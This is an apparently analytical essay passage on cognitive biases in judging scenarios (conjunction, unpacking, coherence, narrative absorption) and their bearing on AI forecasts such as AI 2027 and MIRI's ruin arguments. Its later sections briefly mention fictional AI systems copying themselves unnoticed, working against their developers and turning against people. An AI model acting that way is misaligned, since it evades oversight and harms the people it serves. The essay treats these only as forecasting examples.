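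Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch of a tree of possible causes. Some saw the full tree, and others saw it with three of the main branches removed. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should have risen by the total that the first group gave the three branches. It rose by much less, and the mechanics who saw the shorter tree assigned most of the difference to the remaining listed branches.

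Managers in the hospitality industry made the same mistake in a 1988 experiment by Dubé-Rioux and Russo. The researchers removed six of the twelve causes listed in one branch of a tree, and very little of the probability of those causes moved to "all other", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust enough.

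The obvious explanation is that people don't think of causes the tree doesn't show. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) also considered ambiguity and credibility. People may be unsure which causes a branch covers, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Trusting the tree is not a failure of reasoning, although it leads to the wrong answer if the tree is incomplete.

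### Doctors' diagnoses and prognoses

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them divided a total probability of 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

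Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Those with the long list gave a total of 69% to the same possibilities, which their list split into three extra diagnoses and a narrower "none of the above". The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one, although both groups had the same information about the patient.

In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of only one outcome, knowing that colleagues were judging different ones.

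| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The outcomes exclude one another, so the total should have been 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues compared the four estimates with the frequencies in the medical literature and found them all too high.

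The physicians might have exaggerated whatever they were asked about, or taken the question as a hint that the outcome was likely. To check, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students in Toronto about the same patient. Half estimated the chance that he would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half estimated the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The inflation disappeared when there were only two outcomes, each as specific as the other. The comparison isn't perfect because the students were not experts, but there is no obvious reason why a tendency to exaggerate would affect only specialists.

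Lists can also affect what people do. Another 148 students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who had long taken steroids for lupus, an autoimmune disease. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull, 32% did. Some students may have taken the longer list as advice from a more experienced doctor, which would be a sensible reason to recommend the scan.

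### The number of categories

The way a question divides up the possibilities can affect people's estimates even when it doesn't remind them of any they had overlooked. Everyone knows that a week has seven days, but if the question is whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, people tend to think of two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. If the question is which day will be the hottest, they tend to think of seven. Fox and Rottenstreich tried both wordings in 2003 and found that estimates for Sunday leaned towards one half with the first and towards one seventh with the second.

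Fox and Clemen (2005) call this partition dependence in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Equal probabilities are a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing, but the choice of categories is often arbitrary and depends on how somebody happened to write the question.

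*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such estimates as a mixture of the evidence and an equal split. In a simple version, with n categories,

estimate = (1 − k) × probability suggested by the evidence + k × 1/n,

where k is the weight on the equal split. Suppose the evidence suggests 10% and k is 0.3. If the question offers two categories, the estimate is 7% plus 15%, or 22%. If it offers five, the estimate is 7% plus 6%, or 13%.

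The effect seems to be real but smaller than it first appeared. Ding and Feldman repeated most of Fox and Rottenstreich's experiments with 603 Americans. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reports that at least eight of the eleven effects they measured went in the same direction as the originals, but seven of those were weaker, and two others could have been due to chance.

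Unpacking changes how much evidence people notice for a description, while partition dependence comes from the number of categories. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because a longer list usually has more categories. An equal split among the categories would give gastroenteritis 33% on the doctors' short list and 17% on the long one, and the actual averages were 31% and 16%. Appendicitis is also a well-known cause of pain in the lower right abdomen, so the doctors are unlikely to have needed a reminder of it. Partition dependence may therefore explain much of that result. It could also explain the heart attack estimates, since each physician chose between two options and would have started near 50%.

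The equal-split explanation doesn't explain the experiment on college majors so well. Every question there had the same number of possible answers, yet the totals changed with the evidence. They were highest for the courses that fitted the majors best, as support theory predicts. An equal split between "yes" and "no" would have raised the totals most for the uninformative courses, because people should rely on it more when they know little.

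The same effect can influence surveys about AI. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to divide 100% among five outcomes, the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a lower probability, on average, than they gave extinction or disempowerment when asked about it directly. Partition dependence may have contributed to the difference, since an equal split would give 20% to each of the five outcomes but 50% to each answer to a yes-or-no question. Similarly, experts who divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress may drift towards a third for each.

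### When a list lowers an estimate

In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) found that unpacking an event can reduce its support, contrary to support theory's assumption that unpacking can only raise support or leave it unchanged. They gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short problems, such as one about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely she was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. For others, the question said "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets".

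All three versions describe the same event. Across the seven problems the researchers analysed, the average estimate was 56.2% for the plain description and 57.3% when it mentioned a typical example, such as tarantulas. With an atypical example, such as horses, the average fell to 44.6%. In an earlier experiment, students judged "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than "death from a natural cause".

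Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people already have typical examples in mind when they read a general description, so naming one adds nothing. Naming an atypical example makes people consider a case with little support, and they seem to average that support with the rest instead of adding it. This idea fits an experiment by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood, in which people read a description of Linda, the woman from the bank teller problem. They found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second statement is true whenever the first is.

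An atypical example lowered estimates only when it was part of the event students were judging, not when they had merely thought of it. Other students memorized a list of words that included "horses" before answering the plain question, and their average estimate was 55.0%, almost the same as without the list.

Unpacking with typical examples doesn't always raise estimates either. As Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out, Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted an increase in three problems and found it in two. One of those two was about a trial, where people judged "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more likely than the same outcome described as no guilty verdict. People who read the more general description may have forgotten about hung juries. A list probably raises an estimate most when it includes something that people would find quite likely but had overlooked, but a list of far-fetched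 possibilities may make the whole event seem far-fetched.

### Errors in both directions

These findings suggest that readers of scenarios can overestimate one route to an outcome or underestimate the outcome as a whole. Suppose a government could take control of an AI company by three independent routes, each with a 10% chance, so that the total chance of a takeover is about 27%. One reader studies a detailed story about a single route, compares it with a vague "something else", and gives that route 20%, twice its actual chance. Another reader, who sees no story and is asked only about a takeover, thinks of one way it could happen and says 12%, less than half the actual total.

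Advice to distrust detailed stories would help the first reader but not the second, and it might lower her estimate further. This matters in arguments about AI because some people who expect a disaster say it could happen in many ways.

The evidence is stronger for the first error. In the heart attack experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues compared the physicians' estimates with known frequencies and found that the estimates for specific outcomes were too high. The fault-tree experiments show that people give incompatible estimates for complete and incomplete trees, but not which estimate is closer to the truth, because the longer tree may have drawn too much attention to the causes it named.

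Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities that are equally specific. The reader of a scenario can do the same by listing other ways the future could go, including ways the outcome never happens. If she lists only the routes to the outcome, she may replace one bias with another. In one experiment, 32 men experienced in planning searches for missing people estimated the probability that a lost person was outside the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left gave a higher probability than those who first considered ways the person could still be inside.

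## How people judge by the coherence of a story

People who have to make sense of a lot of evidence more often join it into a single story and judge how well the story holds together, rather than considering each possibility separately. Psychologists have studied this most closely in jurors, who have to decide what happened after hearing facts out of order from witnesses who contradict one another.

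### The story model

*Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) argues that jurors arrange the evidence into a story in which events have causes and people have goals. They fill any gaps from their general knowledge. They also learn what each verdict requires, mostly from the judge's instructions, and choose the verdict that best matches their story. For example, a juror may have to decide whether a man who was "pinned against a wall" was "unable to escape", as a verdict of self-defence requires.

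In this model, a juror bases her verdict on her story, not directly on the evidence. Her confidence depends on how well the story matches the verdict and on the story's coverage, coherence and uniqueness.

Coverage is how much of the credible evidence the story explains. Coherence combines completeness (no important part, such as a motive, is missing), consistency (the story doesn't contradict itself) and plausibility (it resembles events the juror knows about or can imagine). A story is unique if no other coherent story competes with it.

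In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington warn that jurors give too much weight to a story's consistency and plausibility, and too little to the credibility of the witnesses and the strength of each step from the evidence to the conclusion.

Early studies supported the model. Jurors who chose different verdicts told different stories, and they tended to think they had heard sentences that fitted their own story even when they hadn't. But they might have chosen a verdict first and then made up a story to justify it.

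To find out, Pennington and Hastie changed how easy it was to build each side's story. They had 130 students listen to a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for each side. Some students heard a side's evidence in story order, which followed the original events. Others heard the same evidence in witness order, as it was presented in court. The table shows how many voted to convict.

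| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Every student heard the same evidence, yet the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%. This is strong evidence that the ease of building a story affects verdicts, though evidence given in story order may also have been easier to understand and remember. The experiment can't show which order led to better verdicts.

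It also gave a result about uniqueness that Pennington and Hastie had not predicted. Students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident, although two good stories should have made them less sure.

A weak rival story can make the main one seem more convincing. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes a finding by McKenzie, Lee and Chen that mock jurors who heard a weak prosecution story were more likely to convict if they also heard a weak defence story than if they heard none. A scenario might benefit in the same way if its writer compares it only with an unconvincing alternative.

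### Calculating coherence

The philosopher Paul Thagard developed a theory of how claims support one another and a computer program, ECHO, that applies it. Under the principles in his *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, a claim coheres with whatever it helps to explain, and coherence works in both directions. If arson explains a fire, believing in either strengthens belief in the other. Contradictory claims weaken each other.

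A simplified version with four claims shows the consequence. A juror knows that a warehouse burned down, and either arson by the owner or faulty wiring would explain the fire. The juror also wonders whether the owner was in debt, which would explain the arson, but has heard no evidence of it.

Each claim has a strength, where 0 is neutral and higher numbers mean stronger acceptance:

strength = direct evidence + 0.4 × (total strength of linked claims that fit it − strength of any rival claim).

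The claim that there was a fire starts with direct evidence of 0.5, and the other claims start with none. The juror recalculates the strengths until they stop changing. Then a witness reports seeing the owner near the warehouse. This adds direct evidence of 0.3 for arson, and the juror recalculates.

| Claim | Before the sighting | After the sighting | After the sighting, if she never thinks of debt |
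|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse burned down | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| The owner set the fire | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| The owner was in debt | 0.09 | 0.29 | – |
| The wiring was faulty | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The sighting makes the juror more confident about the debt, although the witness said nothing about money. Some of this is reasonable, because people who burn down their own warehouses are more likely than others to be in debt. The juror can also reasonably suspect the wiring less once there is a better explanation.

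She mistakenly counts the sighting twice. It strengthens her belief in the debt, and she then treats the debt as further support for arson. If she had never thought of the debt, her probability of arson would have risen to only 0.57. She has no separate evidence for the debt, but it fills a gap in the story and makes her more confident in the rest.

*The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model* applies this method to verdicts that people reached in one of Pennington and Hastie's studies. When researchers entered the participants' stories into ECHO, the program reached the same verdicts as the participants had. This is only a modest test, because the participants had already shaped the evidence into stories that fitted their verdicts.

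### How a conclusion changes the evidence

A better test is to measure people's opinions of the evidence before and after they reach a conclusion. Holyoak and Simon (1999) did this in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, using an invented lawsuit. An investor called Smith posted a negative message about a software company, Quest, on an online bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, the company went bankrupt, and it sued Smith for libel.

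The two sides disagreed about six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether it had caused the collapse, and whether the internet was more like a newspaper (which can be sued for libel) or a telephone system (which can't). Before reading about the lawsuit, students rated their agreement with similar arguments about unrelated people and companies on a scale from −5 to 5. They rated the arguments again after giving a verdict.

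Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Although the case was evenly balanced, 75% rated their confidence at one of the top two points on a five-point scale.

Their opinions of the arguments had moved toward their verdicts on all six points. On a scale where positive numbers favour Quest, the average for those who chose Quest rose from 0.37 to 1.42, while the average for those who chose Smith fell from −0.20 to −1.56. At first, students found both comparisons for the internet mildly convincing, but by the end they accepted the one that helped their side and rejected the other.

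Holyoak and Simon told some students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and asked them to rate the arguments in the meantime. Most of the change had already happened by then, so the students weren't just defending a verdict they had already given. But they had just said which side they were leaning towards, so we can't tell whether their opinions changed before they had any preference.

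In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon changed one part of the story. Half of the 64 students read that Smith had a history of unscrupulous attacks on companies, and the other half read that he had a history of constructive criticism. Quest won 78% of the verdicts in the first group and 28% in the second.

Smith's past is relevant to his motive, so some difference was reasonable. But students who read about the unscrupulous Smith were also more inclined to think that his message had caused the collapse, and his character is hardly evidence of that. Their opinions about free speech and the newspaper comparison differed in the same direction, but this could have been due to chance.

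People may not notice such changes in themselves. When Holyoak and Simon asked 18 students to recall their original ratings, those who had decided for Smith remembered an average of −1.32, but the actual average was −0.30. Those who had decided for Quest remembered theirs almost exactly. With so few students, this is only weak evidence that people misremember their earlier opinions as closer to their current ones.

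People can also reverse their opinions of the evidence. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, a study of another legal case, found that people who switched to the other verdict changed their view of the facts to match.

Simon and Read (2023) argue in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* that judging by coherence usually serves people well, because it turns conflicting information into a conclusion they can act on. It misleads them when one of the elements is wrong or has too much influence. A reader who accepts one doubtful claim early in a scenario may therefore find the later claims easier to accept, and then take them as support for the first.

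### The narrative fallacy

In *The Black Swan* (2007), the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb uses the term "narrative fallacy" for people's difficulty looking at a sequence of facts without adding an explanation or forcing a link between them. Explanations make facts easier to remember, but Taleb argues that they also make people think they understand events better than they do.

Daniel Kahneman argues in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that people's confidence depends mainly on how coherent a story they can make from the information they have, and much less on how much information there is or how reliable it is. Knowing little can even make people more confident, because a few facts are easier to fit together than many. He describes an experiment in which people who heard only one side of a legal dispute were more confident than people who heard both, although they knew they had heard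 only one side.

According to these ideas, people explain the past too neatly and trust those explanations too much, so they think the future is more predictable than it is.

The experiments on jurors mostly support the claim about the past. They show that people join evidence into a story, adjust the evidence to fit it and become confident in the story. The experiments don't show how often these stories are false, because the cases had no known right answer.

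There is some evidence that people judge predictions in the same way. In one set of experiments, people judged whether a young couple would get married, and their opinions of the evidence and their conclusions influenced each other. Explaining or imagining an outcome also makes it seem more likely, and a plausible cause can make a combination of events seem more likely than one of those events alone. But these findings don't test the whole claim about the future. To do that, researchers would have to give people more and less coherent accounts of the same past events, ask them for forecasts, and compare the forecasts with what happened.

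There is still good reason to trust coherence less in stories about the future. A juror's story has to account for evidence of what happened, and a detail can be worth adding if it explains an otherwise puzzling fact. A scenario can draw on current trends, but there is no evidence yet from the years it describes. Readers have to rely more on whether it is complete, consistent and plausible, and a skilful writer can improve all three without learning anything new about the future.

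Checking a story for consistency is still useful, because a story that contradicts itself can't be true. Judging it by completeness is more misleading, because adding a motive or a missing step never makes the whole story more probable.

### Becoming absorbed in a story

A story can also persuade people by holding their attention. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) defines "transportation" as absorption in a story, with attention, feelings and mental images all focused on its events.

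They measured it with a 15-item questionnaire that included statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it." In most of their experiments, students read a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that the story implied and judged its sympathetic characters more favourably.

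Green and Brock suggest that absorbed readers argue with a story less. People evaluate an argument by comparing it with their own knowledge and opinions, but absorbed readers have less of that knowledge in mind. They also may not want to stop and criticize a story they are enjoying. Stories often imply their conclusions without stating them, which gives readers less to dispute.

In an experiment with 69 people, readers who were more absorbed in a story found fewer "false notes" in it. Absorption may have made them less critical, but noticing mistakes could also have made it harder for other readers to become absorbed.

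Better evidence that absorption changes beliefs comes from an experiment in which Green and Brock varied the instructions they gave to 258 readers. Instructions that made people less absorbed also made them agree less with the story. This shows that absorption matters, but not that it works by reducing counter-arguments. Green and Brock also suggest that stories may persuade by resembling real experience or by creating strong feelings about the characters. In a later review, Green and Appel (2024) still list reduced resistance to persuasion among the possible effects of absorption.

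Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to how absorbed readers were or what they believed afterwards. They didn't test forecasts, but a warning that a scenario is only an illustration may also do little to limit its influence.

### A defence of stories

Relying on stories may be reasonable if there is nothing better. In *Conviction Narrative Theory*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023) argue that many important decisions involve "radical uncertainty", in which people can't list all the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. For example, a virus may mutate in unknown ways, or a new invention may change an industry. On this view, there is no right probability to calculate in such situations, so someone who uses a story isn't failing to calculate it.

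According to their theory, people choose the story that seems to explain the situation best, use it to imagine what would follow from each option, and act on how they feel about what they imagine. One of their examples is a widow who hears a strange noise at night. If she thinks it is a burglar, she may imagine being attacked while investigating unarmed, and so take a baseball bat. She will imagine something quite different if she thinks it is a cat.

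Johnson and colleagues admit that people usually imagine only one future for each option, rather than averaging over several. But they think stories lead to reasonably good decisions, because people can revise a story when their actions turn out badly, and societies tend to pass on stories that have proved useful. A story also helps people stick to a plan despite their doubts, although it can make them ignore evidence that the plan is failing.

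The journal published 27 commentaries with the article. Johnson and colleagues replied in *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought* (2023), which reports wide agreement that stories matter in decisions but deep disagreement about radical uncertainty.

Jinich-Diamant and Christov-Moore suggested that uncertainty is a matter of degree, and that people with little evidence can still use probabilities by relying more on their prior expectations. Johnson and colleagues replied with examples from the economist John Maynard Keynes, such as the price of copper twenty years ahead. They doubted that people have prior probabilities for such things, and thought any numbers people gave would be improvised and have little to do with how people act.

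The psychologist Nick Chater suspected that people make up stories to justify decisions they have already made. Johnson and colleagues accept that this happens, but argue that stories also cause decisions. Pennington and Hastie's experiment supports their argument, because changing the order of the evidence changed the verdicts.

Several commentators complained that the theory explains how people choose between stories but not where the stories come from. Johnson and colleagues agreed that they had no detailed account of this and said that many of people's stories come from those around them. This is a serious gap for anyone who defends stories as a guide to the future, because choosing the best available story doesn't help much if all the available ones are wrong.

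Another commentary, *High-stakes decisions do not require narrative conviction but narrative flexibility* (2023), disputes that people settle on one story. It argues that they keep several possibilities in mind while they decide, and that this flexibility helps them under uncertainty.

Johnson and colleagues make a good case that people often have to act without reliable probabilities, but this doesn't justify treating a more detailed story as more likely. In their reply, they say that people can still judge some possibilities more plausible than others, just as someone can see that one bag contains more black marbles than another without knowing how many are in either. The conjunction rule requires only this kind of comparison, so it applies even to events whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

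## The conjunction objection to AI narratives, and the replies

People used the conjunction rule against stories about future technology long before *AI 2027*. In *Burdensome Details*, a 2007 essay reproduced on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a man who was captivated by a futurist's many attractive details. Yudkowsky told him about the experiment on the invasion of Poland, but the man didn't see its relevance, so Yudkowsky applied the rule to a theory that universes reproduce through black holes made by advanced civilizations. He said universes are more likely to reproduce for some reason, whatever it is, than for this specific one. Until then, the man had felt that each detail supported the theory, but each one was another thing that had to be true.

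Yudkowsky advised readers to add up the absurdity of a story's details instead of averaging it. A reader of the original post on Overcoming Bias suggested a formula for this:

absurdity = −log(probability).

With logarithms to base 2, a claim with a probability of one in eight has an absurdity of 3, and a detail with a probability of one half has an absurdity of 1. Adding two such details to the claim raises the total absurdity to 5, a probability of one in 32. But the average absurdity falls from 3 to about 1.7, so anyone who averages the absurdities instead of adding them will find the longer story easier to believe.

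The best-known version of this objection to *AI 2027* is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. The story reminded him of the Linda problem, because people love vivid scenarios but aren't good at estimating probabilities from them. He called the plot "a house of improbable longshots" and complained that the team had given no probabilities for the steps and no serious analysis of alternatives. For illustration, he supposed that the darker ending needed eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, which makes the chance of all eight about one in 26 billion. He called the chance of that ending within a decade "indistinguishable from zero".

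This calculation exaggerates a good point. For simplicity, Marcus assumed the events were independent, but AI that is very good at AI research would make the next, better system more likely. If the first event has a 5% chance and each of the other seven is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of all eight is about 1%. That is still low, but it is about 270 million times Marcus's figure.

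Marcus also treats delay and failure as much the same. He says that if one of the longshots arrives late, the whole timeline moves back, and that if any step doesn't happen, "the entire scenario falls apart". A late step makes the dates wrong, but the outcome may still happen.

Another criticism is that stories built one plausible step at a time omit setbacks. People often underestimate how long their own projects will take because they imagine everything going to plan, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. A scenario writer can make the same mistake about the whole world by leaving out wars, recessions and scandals. In an exchange quoted by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, objected that their forecast assumed no outside event would interrupt the supply of money or computing power. The conjunction rule implies only that the exact story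 is unlikely, but if this criticism is right, the story also happens too fast.

### The most likely path and the median

Eli Lifland and his co-authors reply that they never claimed the exact story was likely. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wrote *AI 2027* because they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. In the launch material, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they called the story their "best guess" and themselves "highly uncertain", and hoped it would "rhyme with reality". They warned that the forecast was much less well grounded after 2026, and that the progress shown in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

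This clears them of a conjunction error, since they never rated the whole story as more likely than one of its parts. It doesn't fully answer Marcus, who wanted probabilities, because "highly uncertain" could mean they give the story a 1% chance or a 30% chance.

Kokotajlo and colleagues largely agree with their critics about interruptions, for the reason Lifland gave about rare events. They suppose that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance. If these are independent, the most likely of the eight combinations is that none of them happens, but its probability is only 34%, compared with 15% for only a crash and 3% for all three. A blogger called Yitzi wrote a scenario in which a crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests all slow AI down, and Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that it could happen.

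Choosing the most likely event at each step doesn't always produce the most likely scenario. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of regulating AI and a 40% chance of leaving it alone. If it regulates, it may do so in ten equally likely ways, each with an overall probability of 6%. If it doesn't, one particular event has a 90% chance of following, which gives that path an overall probability of 36%. A writer who starts with regulation because it is more likely will end up with a 6% scenario instead of the 36% one.

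Interruptions also help to explain why the most likely date for an AI milestone can be earlier than the median. Delays can last for decades, but an event can't happen before today. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for the year in which AI first beats top experts at nearly all tasks:

| Year | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
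| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48% | 100% |

If no later year gets more than 12%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2029, and there is a 75% chance that it won't have happened by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* had a similar gap. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 before publication, but the team kept the original year, partly because "it would be annoying to change", according to Astral Codex Ten.

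Journalists later confused the two figures. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles in the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers that compared the year the team had originally considered most likely with a new date based on median assumptions. This made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's actual median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team defines as AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. The year in the scenario's title made the mistake easy to make, and the team admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

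### When a detail turns out to be false

Another reply is that the core claim can be true even if most of the details are false. The strength of this reply depends on which details are false.

Take the forecaster in the table, and let the core claim be that AI will beat top experts at nearly all tasks by the end of 2029. She gives this 52%. She then reads a story in which it happens in 2027 after AI has greatly sped up AI research, China has stolen the leading system and a government committee has taken charge of the company. She gives 2027 a probability of 20%, and the three details 90%, 30% and 20%, each given what comes before it. The probability of the whole story is

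0.20 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.20 ≈ 1%.

Suppose she learns that one of the details will not come true by the end of 2029. She had thought a theft was 30% likely if the core claim was true and 10% likely if it was false. She had thought a large speed-up of AI research was 90% likely if the claim was true and 30% likely if it was false. Bayes' rule gives her new estimates.

| What she learns | Exact story | Core claim |
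|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 52% |
| There will be no theft | 0% | 46% |
| AI will not greatly speed up AI research | 0% | 13% |

Either discovery makes the exact story false. The missing theft hardly affects the core claim, but the missing speed-up removes most of the reason to believe it. Defenders of a scenario therefore can't dismiss every failed detail as unimportant.

In *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’*, a reader reviewing the scenario thinks it would be hard for Agent-2, one of the fictional AI systems, to copy itself onto other servers unnoticed, but adds that this doesn't affect the scenario much. The core disagreements are about the speed of progress and about abilities far beyond those of humans. For example, the reviewer doubts that software could make AI research 50% faster by early 2026, because companies depend more on good organisation than on tools. The reviewer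 finds most of the story realistic except for three or four places where it introduces science-fiction technology, and a sceptical reader should concentrate on those.

A core claim also needs its own evidence. Marcus complained that the claim about AI having a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution was "simply asserted". He thought an appendix made a decent case that AI could be better than humans at programming by 2027, but pointed out that the story depended on much more, including AI systems developing their own drives and turning against people. Describing how these things might fit together isn't evidence that any of them will happen.

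### Errors that a vague story would hide

*AI 2027* also defends detail because it lets other people find mistakes in a forecast. A forecast that "AI will become very powerful" could hardly be shown wrong in 2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo could check *AI 2027* line by line. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. AI agents started to work more independently, but people didn't use them especially heavily through workplace chat programs, which the scenario had said they would.

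Even a precise prediction can be hard to grade. The team had published a graph predicting how long a programming task AI could complete, but the graph contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the graph.

The forecast's details also helped its critics. Steve Newman noticed that it relied on AI making research about 250 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that stay slow limit how much the whole can speed up. If 1% of the work can't be sped up, the whole can't become more than 100 times faster, and a 250-fold increase requires that part to be less than 0.4%. The core claim was therefore itself a conjunction, since every important part of research had to speed up. Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that tasks which are hard to automate wouldn't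 hold up AI that was better than humans at all of them. Greenblatt thought a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be very important, which narrowed the disagreement to one part that people can study.

Critics could also bet against the forecast. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the team's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that the scenario would prove less accurate than an earlier one by Kokotajlo. Kulveit would win $100 or lose $800, so the bet made sense only if he was at least 89% sure. The team particularly wanted bets of the form "if AI progress explodes in 2027 or 2028, X will happen", which would test the story's other details separately from its date.

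But the authors don't always correct an error once it is found. Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, a later system in the story, does nothing when its developers discover that it has been working against them. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had thought of it before publication, but didn't change the plot because he could see several possible explanations. A reader absorbed in the story may miss a gap that an expert might notice. The benefits of checking also come mostly after publication, when many people have already formed an opinion.

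### Catastrophe and safety as "and" or "or"

Some people who expect a catastrophe reply that survival is the outcome that requires several things to go right. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was answering people who thought he expected catastrophe despite seeing it as a small share of the possible outcomes. He believes that most possible outcomes are catastrophic. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that to avoid it, people must find a way to use AGI that prevents global destruction, solve the technical problem of controlling it, and work in organisations that can manage it safely.

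Marcus's argument has the opposite form.

| Argument | Catastrophe | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Every step must happen ("and") | One missing step is enough ("or") |
| Soares | One failure is enough ("or") | Everything must go right ("and") |

Anyone can turn a list of steps to catastrophe into a list of ways to be safe, or the reverse, because "not all of these" always means the same as "at least one of these is missing". So we can't use logic to decide which form is correct.

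Suppose someone gives each of Marcus's eight steps a 50% chance, treats them as independent and concludes that the chance of catastrophe is 0.4%. Someone else does the same with Soares's three requirements and concludes that the chance of survival is 12.5%. If every future ends in either catastrophe or survival, the two chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to about 13%. Both lists must leave out other routes to the outcomes they describe. People might also survive because AGI proves too hard to build, because governments stop it, or because it turns out to be harmless even though nobody solved the technical problem. Soares left deliberate misuse out of his estimate, and including it would add routes to catastrophe.

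Assuming independence makes catastrophe look too unlikely in Marcus's calculation, and it would do the same to safety if applied to Soares's three requirements. If those requirements were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability below about 46% to bring the chance of survival under 10%. But a careful organisation that solves the technical problem may also be better at managing AGI. If the three always succeeded or failed together, the chance of survival could be as high as 46%.

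MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues for the narrower claim that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. It lists several advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which might be enough. Engineers can design an AI specifically for such work, and unlike a human brain, it can use more computing power.

This is a good reason not to multiply the probabilities of the advantages together, but all the advantages depend on someone building such an AI. If there is a 40% chance of that by 2035, and four independent advantages each have a 50% chance of being enough, the probability that at least one is enough is 94%, and the probability of the whole claim is 94% of 40%, or about 38%. Adding more advantages could never raise it above 40%, so most of the disagreement should be about whether such an AI will be built by then.

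The choice between "and" and "or" can also affect readers. In the experiment with marbles, people seemed to overestimate the chance that every event in a series would happen. Readers may therefore overestimate the chance of catastrophe when they read *AI 2027* and the chance of safety when they read Soares's requirements.

Listing several routes to an outcome can also mislead. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly, and then to consider several ways this could have happened. This helps find dangers that a single story would miss, but it is a biased way to estimate probability because the list includes only routes to one outcome.

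### How the forecasts have turned out

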